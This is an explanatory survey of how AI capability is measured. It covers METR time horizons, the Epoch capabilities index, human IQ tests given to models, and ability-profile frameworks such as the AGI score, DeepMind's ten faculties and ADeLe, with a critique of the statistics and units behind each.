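The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half, or 2 to the power of *a*/*b*. With invented values of *a* = 7 and *b* = 1, the 50% horizon is 128 minutes and the 80% horizon is 49 minutes. The S-curve is the same as in the Epoch index, except that human time replaces the difficulty estimated from the models' own scores.

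A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than someone who already knows the code.

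In 2026, METR's original tasks became too easy to measure the best models precisely. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few very long tasks and the model could do most of them. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds tasks that take people far longer and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. In METR's original plot, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every four months.

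Kinniment and colleagues also reported that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Estimating a model's horizon requires enough tasks that the model fails, and those tasks now take people days. Timing two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. Many tasks that models still find difficult are also hard to mark. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long horizon on tasks with checkable answers is therefore weak evidence about work that depends on judgement.

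The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. This is expected if the human times are all too long or all too short by a similar factor, because that shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. However, METR may have recruited stronger experts for the harder tasks, which would change the slope, and the analysis could not rule this out. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the sample is also small, with only 14 tasks covering the range from one to four hours, where the horizons of the leading models of 2025 fell.

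### The objection about units

The intervals on both scales come partly from the formulas, and so does the rate of AI improvement they appear to show. On the Epoch curve, for a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% is two. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that other S-shaped curves can fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently. Lewis accepts that this choice of curve hardly alters the broad trend, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models.

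The assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape matters more. Suppose models are improving more slowly, but new benchmarks separate them over a narrower range of ability, so a small improvement raises scores a lot. Only the assumption of a common shape makes it possible to distinguish this from steady progress. Without it, the scores show which model is better but not by how much.

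This affects the evidence that progress sped up in 2024. The index's rate of growth nearly doubled that year, and Epoch AI found that growth in METR's horizons rose by 40% from October. Lewis suggests that the two measures may share a distortion. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many test the mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning that reasoning models are good at. At about the same time, the leading models moved from METR's shortest tasks to longer ones, which may also separate models more sharply. It is hard to tell a real acceleration from this distortion with existing data, and both could have contributed. Epoch AI also notes that the acceleration appears in measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, so it may not be general.

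Time is a real unit, but each added minute of time horizon may not represent the same gain in ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to the horizon, this update would have been a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. If capability is instead measured in doublings of the horizon, the update was an advance of 1.3 doublings, which is easier to believe.

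Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and estimated how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human, without assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted held-out results better than the usual straight line did. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, because horizons are calculated without release dates. The horizon also remains useful for deciding how long a task to give a model, however it relates to ability.

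### Which benchmarks enter, and indexes with several axes

A combined score also depends on which tests go into it. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, meaning that its results there match what the formula predicts for a model with an overall score of 170. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167, so an index with more programming tests could rank Fable 5.1 above it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the two models tied at 53 on a rival index with different tests. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves also doubles its weight in the Epoch index without adding information. Epoch AI runs many of the tests itself, which limits the effect of developers publishing only their best results, but developers can still train their models to do well on popular benchmarks.

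A single scale works worst when it has to include people. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single order of difficulty fits both. The four-axis version of the Epoch index, published in 2026, gives each test-taker four abilities and each benchmark four weights, which determine how much each ability counts towards the score. It includes nine groups of people, from the average person to committees of experts. It predicted scores left out of the fitting much better than a single scale did.

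Its creators named the axes after the benchmarks that define them most clearly: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks that a model does on its own), and older question-answering tests. By August 2026 the best models had passed every human group in science, although scores on those tests depend more on breadth of recall than on the ability to do research. On agentic tasks they were about level with skilled generalists. On abstract puzzles they had probably passed the average person but not the experts. No one had run the latest models on the older question-answering tests, so the apparent human lead there doesn't show that people are still ahead.

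These placements are uncertain because only 6% of the possible scores exist. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last, to get a stable set of axes. Even then, four of the ten fitting runs placed the human groups differently, and in those four the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles.

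## Human IQ tests given to AI models

By mid-2026 the best AI models scored above 130 on human IQ tests, a level that only about 2% of people reach. An IQ score ranks a person among other people, so it can compare models with people on a single scale only if it means the same thing for both. There are good reasons to doubt that it does.

### How psychologists calculate an IQ

The developers of an IQ test write a pool of items, such as word definitions, sums and pattern puzzles, and try them out on people. They keep the items that separate stronger test-takers from weaker ones. Then they give the finished test to a norming sample, a large group that resembles the population, and convert the number of right answers to a scale on which the sample has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15:

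$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15z$$

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations a person scores above or below the sample's average. Someone who does better than 84% of the sample is one standard deviation above average and gets 115.

An IQ is therefore a rank among people, not an amount of ability. A person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as able as one with an IQ of 70, and the step from 100 to 115 may be a larger or smaller gain in ability than the step from 130 to 145. The score also depends on which people the test-taker is compared with. If someone with 25 right answers does better than 84% of all adults but only half of engineering students, their IQ is 115 on a scale for adults and 100 on a scale for engineering students.

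The scale is least reliable at the extremes, because few people in the sample score that high or low. Only about one person in 740 scores above 145 and one in 32,000 above 160, so a sample of 2,000 people would probably contain nobody above 160. Dolan (2026) reports in *What is the highest IQ ever recorded?* that specialists in mental measurement are sceptical of the IQs of 228 and 230 often attributed to two famous people. On this scale, fewer than one person in 10¹⁷ would score 228 or above, and far fewer than 10¹⁷ people have ever lived.

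### TrackingAI's public and private tests

The best-known IQ scores for AI models come from TrackingAI, a website where Maxim Lott gives models two tests. The public one is an online test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. It has 35 puzzles in which the test-taker picks the shape that completes a pattern.

Early models often misread the puzzle pictures. *AIs ranked by IQ* reports that ChatGPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly but chose the wrong answer because of such a misreading. The solution was to describe every puzzle in words, precisely enough that a clever blind person could draw it. ChatGPT-4 then averaged 13 right answers out of 35 over two attempts. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, got 25, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*.

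Since models may have trained on the public puzzles, Lott also wrote a private set and kept it offline. Scores on the two tests can differ widely. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported that in April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the private one. Those scores correspond to the 99th and 86th percentiles. o3 may have learned the public puzzles or very similar ones, but the private test's scale may also be too strict. Setting an accurate scale requires testing thousands of people, which is hard to do while keeping the questions secret.

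In July 2026, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the private test and became the first models above 130, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 130, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). Their score is 20 points above o3's 15 months earlier. This rise is better evidence of improvement than scores on the public test, where GPT-5.2 Pro had already reached 147 in December 2025, according to Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI*. The July figures predate OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

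Models have also become better at reading puzzles presented as images. Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) ranked 24 models on the public test in June 2025, and all those that received images ranked below the top ten. A year later, the versions of GPT-5.6 that received images scored 136 on the private test, the same as the text versions.

### AI IQ and its hand-drawn curves

A website called AI IQ, which the engineer and investor Ryan Shea launched in May 2026, gives models an IQ without giving them an IQ test. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* explains the method. Shea took 12 existing benchmarks and sorted them into abstract puzzles, mathematics, programming and academic knowledge. A curve for each benchmark converts the model's score to an IQ, and the final figure is the average of the four areas:

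$$\text{IQ} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(\text{IQ}_{\text{abstract}} + \text{IQ}_{\text{math}} + \text{IQ}_{\text{programming}} + \text{IQ}_{\text{academic}})$$

Shea set the curves by hand. Benchmarks that are easy, or that models are more likely to have trained on, have lower ceilings, so a high score on them can't raise a model's IQ much. Missing results lower a model's IQ, so developers can't gain by leaving out a weak area. At launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with about 136, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had about 132. GPT-4 Turbo, from 2023, had about 75.

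These numbers are not IQs in the usual sense, because the curves do not come from a human sample. An IQ of 75 should mean that about 95% of people would do better. The benchmarks include graduate-level science questions, on which most people score little better than chance, and research-level mathematics that most people couldn't begin, so it is very unlikely that 95% of people would beat GPT-4 Turbo on them.

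Averaging causes a second problem. Few people are far above average at everything, so a person who averages 136 across four areas is rarer than one who scores 136 in a single area. If the areas correlate at 0.5 in people, the average has a standard deviation of

$$15 \times \sqrt{\frac{1 + 3 \times 0.5}{4}} \approx 11.9$$

An average of 136 is then about three standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of about 145. The average also doesn't show how uneven a model's scores are, which was the most common complaint when the site appeared. A model that scores 150 in three areas and 70 in the fourth averages 130, the same as a model that scores 130 in all four.

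AI IQ is better understood as a combined benchmark score than as an IQ. It may rank models sensibly, but it will need new benchmarks to keep doing so. By September 2026, GPT-6 had already scored 98.5% and 95.0% on the two sets of abstract puzzles that the site used at launch, according to ARC Prize, which runs them.

### Wechsler subtests

Clinical psychologists usually report several separate scores as well as an overall IQ, and for AI models the separate scores have been much more informative. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) adapted 11 subtests of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard clinical IQ test, for six models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers turned the items into text or text with pictures and left out tasks that require hands, such as arranging blocks, so there is no score for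 processing speed. Clinical psychologists marked the answers by the normal rules. The three scores in the table each have a human mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
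| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

GPT-4o's three scores average 116, but that average isn't representative of any of them. Its verbal score is 83 points above its perceptual score. If the two scores correlate at 0.5 in people, fewer than one person in 50 million would have a verbal score that far above their perceptual score.

The models did worst at completing visual patterns, fitting shapes together and noticing what was missing from a picture. All six scored 1 on the missing-part task, where the human average is 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the average adult on one perceptual task, a set of puzzles about balancing scales.

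Scores at the top and bottom of a human test can't show much further change, so the team wrote nine harder tests with 428 items in total. For example, people repeat at most nine digits in the human test, while the new test has strings of up to 1,600 digits. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the six Gemini models they tested, from oldest to newest.

| Task | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
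|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a number string in reverse | 38.9 | 88.9 | 100 |
| Balancing scales, described in words | 46.2 | 89.7 | 97.4 |
| Balancing scales, shown in pictures | 30.8 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| Completing a visual pattern | 28.9 | 62.2 | 80.0 |
| Noticing what is missing from a picture | 53.1 | 63.3 | 79.6 |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that visual perception "remained largely stagnant" and that scaling alone may not overcome the limits of current designs. In their results, however, progress in visual perception looks more delayed than limited. The picture version of the scales task trailed the written version by 20 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro but matched it two models later. The score for noticing missing parts stayed flat between Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash, then rose by 26 points. That test has only 49 items, so each score could be off by 12 points or more, but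 the rise is probably real. The researchers also suggest that models may have had too little visual training material, which fits these late gains better than a fixed limit does.

The new tests can't give an IQ, because the researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash as the reference point instead of a human sample.

### Raven's matrices in pictures and text

Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test from the 1930s, uses the same kind of pattern puzzle as the Mensa test. Psychologists consider it a standard measure of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Researchers at the University of Southern California gave similar puzzles to 24 models that accept images. The open-source models "couldn't get anything out of it", one of the researchers said in USC Viterbi's *Does ChatGPT Belong in Mensa?* (2024), while closed models such as GPT-4V did better.

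Haznitrama and colleagues included Raven's puzzles in their psychological tests and compared a picture version with a text version. The picture version has 140 three-by-three grids of shapes, each with one missing cell and eight possible answers, so random guessing scores 12.5% on average. In the text version, each cell contains a string of letters, digits or symbols that follows hidden rules. For example, the number of capital letters may increase by one from cell to cell.

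| Test-taker | Pictures | Text, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 56% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 10% | 69% |

People did far better than all three models on the picture puzzles but worse than all three on the text puzzles. Qwen3-VL-235B did best of the ten models on the picture puzzles, with 49%. The human text score comes from only nine people, but the reversal is too large to be explained by the small sample.

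Some models described shapes that were not in the picture. Others chose an elaborate rule, such as a symmetry across the whole grid, instead of a simple one. Hints about the kind of pattern to look for made no significant difference on average, so the models' main problem was probably not that they failed to consider the right kind of rule.

In a box-searching test, the test-taker should avoid boxes that can't contain a hidden token. People made mistakes mostly because they forgot which boxes they had opened, and their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves. The models could always see their earlier moves, yet GPT-5 scored only 0.63 on the harder picture version. It scored 0.99 when a text description was added. Results also varied a lot between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs of the easier picture version, with a standard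 deviation of 0.38, so a single run would have been a poor measure of its ability.

These were models from 2025, and later ones read pictures better, as the results for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show.

### When the same score means different things

Before psychologists compare two groups of people on a test, they check for measurement invariance, which means that the same score reflects the same ability in both groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that nobody should read a model's score on a human test as a human trait without this check. The formal condition is

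$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

where *X* is the score, ξ is the ability, *g* is the group and *F* is the distribution of scores. Once we know someone's ability, knowing their group should tell us nothing more about their likely score. Suppose that English and French pupils are equally good at arithmetic and take a test of word problems in English. The French pupils will probably score lower, so the test is not invariant and their scores understate their arithmetic.

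Sühr and colleagues tested the condition on a personality questionnaire. In a sample of 470 people, open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in answers to an item about being inventive, compared with about 6% in 100 runs of GPT-4. The questionnaire therefore doesn't measure the same thing in GPT-4 as in people. This is weak evidence about IQ tests, because answers to personality items are self-descriptions, while puzzles have right answers. Sühr and colleagues also acknowledge that treating repeated runs of one model as a population is questionable.

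Haznitrama and colleagues provide more relevant evidence, because they checked whether models and people found the same versions of their tests difficult. Two people typically agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.79. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people about as well (0.72 and 0.79), but for the other eight models the correlation was near zero or negative. A model and a person with the same total score could therefore have earned it on different tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the strongest models tested, so invariance may improve as models do, though ten models are too few to be sure.

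The same score might mean different things for a person and a model. Most people in a norming sample have had little practice with the puzzles, but a model may have trained on thousands of similar ones, or on the test itself. Memory tasks differ even more. A person who repeats a string of digits has to hold them in mind, while a model has them in its input the whole time, so the task is closer to copying. This may be why all six models in the Wechsler study got the maximum score for it. Time limits don't carry over to models either. Haznitrama and colleagues allowed some models up to 60,000 tokens of reasoning for one matrix puzzle, and there is no obvious way to convert that into minutes for a person. A model that receives a puzzle in words also doesn't have to interpret an image, which is part of what the human scale measures.

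Even a test that works differently for models could be useful if its scores predicted other abilities, as people's IQs help predict how well they will do at school and at work. Models' scores on the picture matrices that Haznitrama and colleagues used were almost unrelated to their scores on standard benchmarks. The matrix scores did correlate at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles, but only six models had taken both tests. The matrices may therefore predict little besides skill at visual puzzles.

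Professional exams raise the same problem. We can usually assume that someone who passes the bar exam won't invent court cases, so the exam doesn't need to test for that. GPT-4 passed the exam, but Sühr and colleagues note that a US judge later sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases that an AI had generated.

### Comparing models with human norms

The best defence of human tests is that they compare how well models and people solve the puzzles, whether or not they measure intelligence. A model that solves more puzzles than 99% of the norming sample is better at those puzzles than 99% of people, however it solves them. Sühr and colleagues accept that such comparisons can be informative about what models can do. They compare an IQ score for a model to a pulse reading from a robot arm, which has no pulse, but the analogy is weaker for ability tests because the model does solve the puzzles.

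This defence works only when people and models take the same test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score on puzzles from the Wechsler scales meets this condition fairly well, since the human norms are sound and the model had to read pictures as people do. A score on the written version of the Mensa puzzles does not meet it, because the human scale comes from people who saw pictures. The format can matter a lot. In the Raven results, people scored about half as much on text puzzles as on picture ones. GPT-5.6's score of 136 with image input is a fairer comparison if TrackingAI's private scale is accurate.

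Even a fair comparison covers only the tasks in the test. ETtoday reported in a headline that GPT-5.6 had a higher IQ than 99% of people, but cautioned that the test leaves out factual accuracy, tool use and long projects. In people, a high score on pattern puzzles is reasonable evidence of other abilities because the abilities correlate. That inference can fail badly for a model, as when GPT-4o scored well on the verbal part of the Wechsler test but poorly on the visual puzzles.

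Sühr and colleagues want researchers to replace human tests with tests designed for AI, but these would have some of the same problems. A norming sample has to represent a population, and it is unclear what counts as the population of AI models, because thousands of public models are modified copies of a few. Invariance can also fail between two models. MMLU, for example, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so extra training in law can raise a model's average without making it more capable in general. Human norms do come from a well-defined population, so they are useful for finding specific tasks on which a model is much better or worse than people.

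## Scoring separate mental abilities

A single score can hide large differences between abilities, as it did in GPT-4o's Wechsler results. Several research groups therefore publish an ability profile, a set of separate scores, sometimes with a total. Most take their list of abilities from research on people, and that list may not suit AI models.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The most influential list of human mental abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) explains that the theory arranges these abilities in three levels. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering the gist of a story, are at the bottom. Broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge and processing speed are in the middle, and the general factor is at the top.

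Psychologists worked out these levels from correlations between tests. Suppose scores on pattern puzzles and number series correlate at 0.7 across a group of people, and so do scores on vocabulary and history questions. But each of the first two tests correlates with each of the last two at only 0.4. The high correlations within each pair suggest two broad abilities, reasoning and knowledge. The general factor accounts for the weaker correlations between the pairs. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow the theory.

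### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". It scores models on ten broad abilities, each divided into narrower ones and worth 10% of the total. A model that scores 100% counts as AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
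|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a term from economics | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
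| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Identify the higher of two notes | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy text for 60 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Of the 30 points GPT-5 gained, 12 came from tasks with images or sound, which the 2023 version of GPT-4 could not process. The other 18 came from reasoning (7), mathematics (6), reading and writing (4) and general knowledge (1).

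Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and keep it. A tester might show a model the draft of a novel and ask the next day how it ends. Training stores many facts in a model's parameters, but ordinary use doesn't change those parameters. Users often compensate by putting everything relevant, such as all the code for a project, into the model's input. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

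In August 2026, the Hendrycks and colleagues website still listed official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Today's best models would probably score higher than GPT-5's 4% for visual processing, given how much Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 improved on visual puzzles.

The score also isn't based on a fixed set of questions. The paper describes tasks, and anyone can test a model on them and judge the answers. Developers can't easily train for such a test, but two graders may give the same model different totals. It is unclear what a typical adult would score. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, not just someone with a college degree, so many educated people would presumably fall short of "AGI".

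The list may also leave out something important. *a bad definition of agi*, an essay written a week after the paper, describes a model that made a change the user had requested and said the change was a bad idea only when asked. A sensible colleague would have said so first, and this kind of judgement doesn't clearly belong to any of the ten abilities.

### What the average hides

A model with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if the zero were for long-term memory storage, the model would have a form of amnesia despite its high score. They recommend reporting the score for each ability.

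Fourati proposes changing how the scores are combined. For *n* abilities with scores *s*, the generalised mean is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give weak abilities more influence on the result. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, gives the harmonic mean at *p* = −1, and approaches the lowest single score as *p* approaches −∞.

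| Scores on ten abilities | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 50% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The stricter means expose the weakness but can also hide progress. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a minimum of 0%, although GPT-5 is far better at mathematics and reasoning. As a compromise, Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%.

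These figures depend on an arbitrary choice. The geometric mean of any profile with a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing it with one hundredth would give about 39%, and no memory test is precise enough to distinguish the two values. Fourati also argues that 24% is realistic because GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles. This is weak support, since a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are not in the same units.

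Strict averages also give lower scores when the list of abilities is more detailed, because researchers are more likely to find a zero when they divide an ability more finely. GPT-5 earned 70% of the marks for on-the-spot reasoning but zero for adapting to an unstated rule, one of the five narrower abilities in that category. Fourati's weighted geometric mean of those five scores is 19%.

The ordinary average has a similar problem, because the choice of categories determines the weights. Three of the ten abilities in the AGI score concern memory, where GPT-5 does badly. If those three were combined into one ability and the resulting eight had equal weights, GPT-5 would score 65%. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics were combined instead, GPT-5 would score 47%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable.

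How much a weakness matters depends on the job. A model with no long-term memory can still translate a letter well, but it would struggle to manage a project for six months. Its average score across abilities would overstate how well it could manage the project, and its lowest score would understate how well it could translate the letter, so anyone deciding whether to use a model needs the separate scores.

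### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework that compares models with a sample of people and has no total score. It lists ten "faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Ryan Burnell also led the 2023 study that found three factors in the scores of 29 models.

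The evaluation has three stages. First, researchers test an AI system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have trained on them, and an independent organisation should check the tasks and results. Next, the researchers give the same tasks, instructions and tools to a large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty.

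Burnell and colleagues expect that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would do well in many real situations. If people's scores on the faculties correlate at 0.5, only about one person in 11 meets this standard, and if the scores were unrelated, only about one in a thousand would. A system could therefore fail the standard and still be more capable overall than most people.

The framework also tests whole systems, including any built-in tools, because users rarely encounter a model without them. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the result reflects its searching more than its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard search as a workaround that masks weak memory, so they could give a poor memory score to a product that does well under this framework.

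The three profiles in DeepMind's paper belong to hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found existing benchmarks inadequate, particularly for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. DeepMind therefore ran a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, offering $200,000 for tests of those four faculties and of executive functions. Entries closed in April and DeepMind planned to announce the results on 1 June. The blog post announcing the contest, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), still named no winners in late November, but zxsimon, in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, reports winning a prize with a teammate for a test of executive functions. DeepMind asked entrants to build tests and try them on leading models, but a full profile would also require the human baselines.

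On 24 November 2026, DeepMind launched another benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, which has 544 prompts (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reported that it tests whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time, and that a three-week contest offers $50,000 for tasks that the best models still fail. Reliability is not one of the ten faculties, but it affects scores on all of them. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time has only a 77% chance of getting it right five times in a row.

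### Predicting success from a task's demands

A profile is more useful if it can predict how a model will do on a new task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for making such predictions, called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). It rates test questions and models on the same scales.

Eleven of the 18 scales are for abilities such as logical reasoning, five are for areas of knowledge, and two are for other sources of difficulty (how unusual a question is and how much work it involves). Each scale has written descriptions of its levels, from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. A puzzle about where someone will look for an object that was moved in their absence might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the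 18 scales.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To measure logical reasoning at level 3, for example, they used only questions that demand no more than level 3 on any other scale, so that a failure is less likely to come from missing knowledge. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low.

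They trained a simple program for each model to make the predictions more accurate, using the ratings and the model's past results. The program also used a nineteenth rating, for how hard the answer is to guess. They measured its accuracy with AUROC, which is the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

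| What the program predicts | AUROC, average over 15 models |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 |

A language model trained to predict success directly from the text of a question did as well as ADeLe's program on familiar tasks (0.84), slightly worse on unfamiliar tasks (0.79), and much worse on unfamiliar benchmarks. It took 300 hours to train for each model, compared with four seconds for ADeLe's program.

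Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models like GPT-4o. This figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not the share of correct predictions. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been 71% accurate.

The profiles also suggest that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models did better at logic and quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested that last ability. In two model families, the largest model was barely more able than the second largest. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and there were too few very hard questions to measure the best of them well.

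ADeLe can also help explain why studies disagree about whether AI can reason. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on another, because the second is more demanding. The ratings also show that many tests measure more than their names suggest. For example, a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required considerable ability on most of the other scales.

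### Whether human categories fit models

These methods all borrow categories from research on people, but not the same ones. Hendrycks and colleagues give three of their ten abilities to memory and one to speed. DeepMind has a single faculty for memory and none for speed, since speed depends partly on hardware. It also does not divide memory into short-term and long-term, because that division reflects how human brains work. ADeLe has no scale for memory or speed, and Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed "not very insightful for AI systems". By their standard, at least a fifth of the AGI score is based on abilities that provide little insight into a model.

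Models can also be very uneven within a category. In auditory processing, for example, GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech but none for rhythm or musical judgement. In people, the narrow abilities within a category usually correlate, so a high score on one is evidence about the others, but that inference would have failed for GPT-5. Similarly, on the picture and text versions of Raven's matrices, several models reasoned well about symbols but badly about shapes.

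Factor studies could in principle show how models' abilities divide, but the ADeLe Team points out that they can detect only abilities that vary between the models they compare. If every model lacks long-term memory storage, that ability won't appear as a factor, even though it may be the most important thing the models lack. The single factor that most studies found is therefore weak evidence that models have only one ability, and it doesn't support the human categories.

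ADeLe's predictions are better evidence that human categories are useful, but they don't show that these particular categories are correct. Zhou and colleagues got similar accuracy after merging the scales into 11 broader ones, and even with only six of the original scales. The ADeLe Team says the initial choice of categories matters little as long as researchers check which ones predict results. The team also reports that its scales are only moderately correlated, but these are correlations between the demands of questions, and two abilities that questions demand separately can still rise together in every model.

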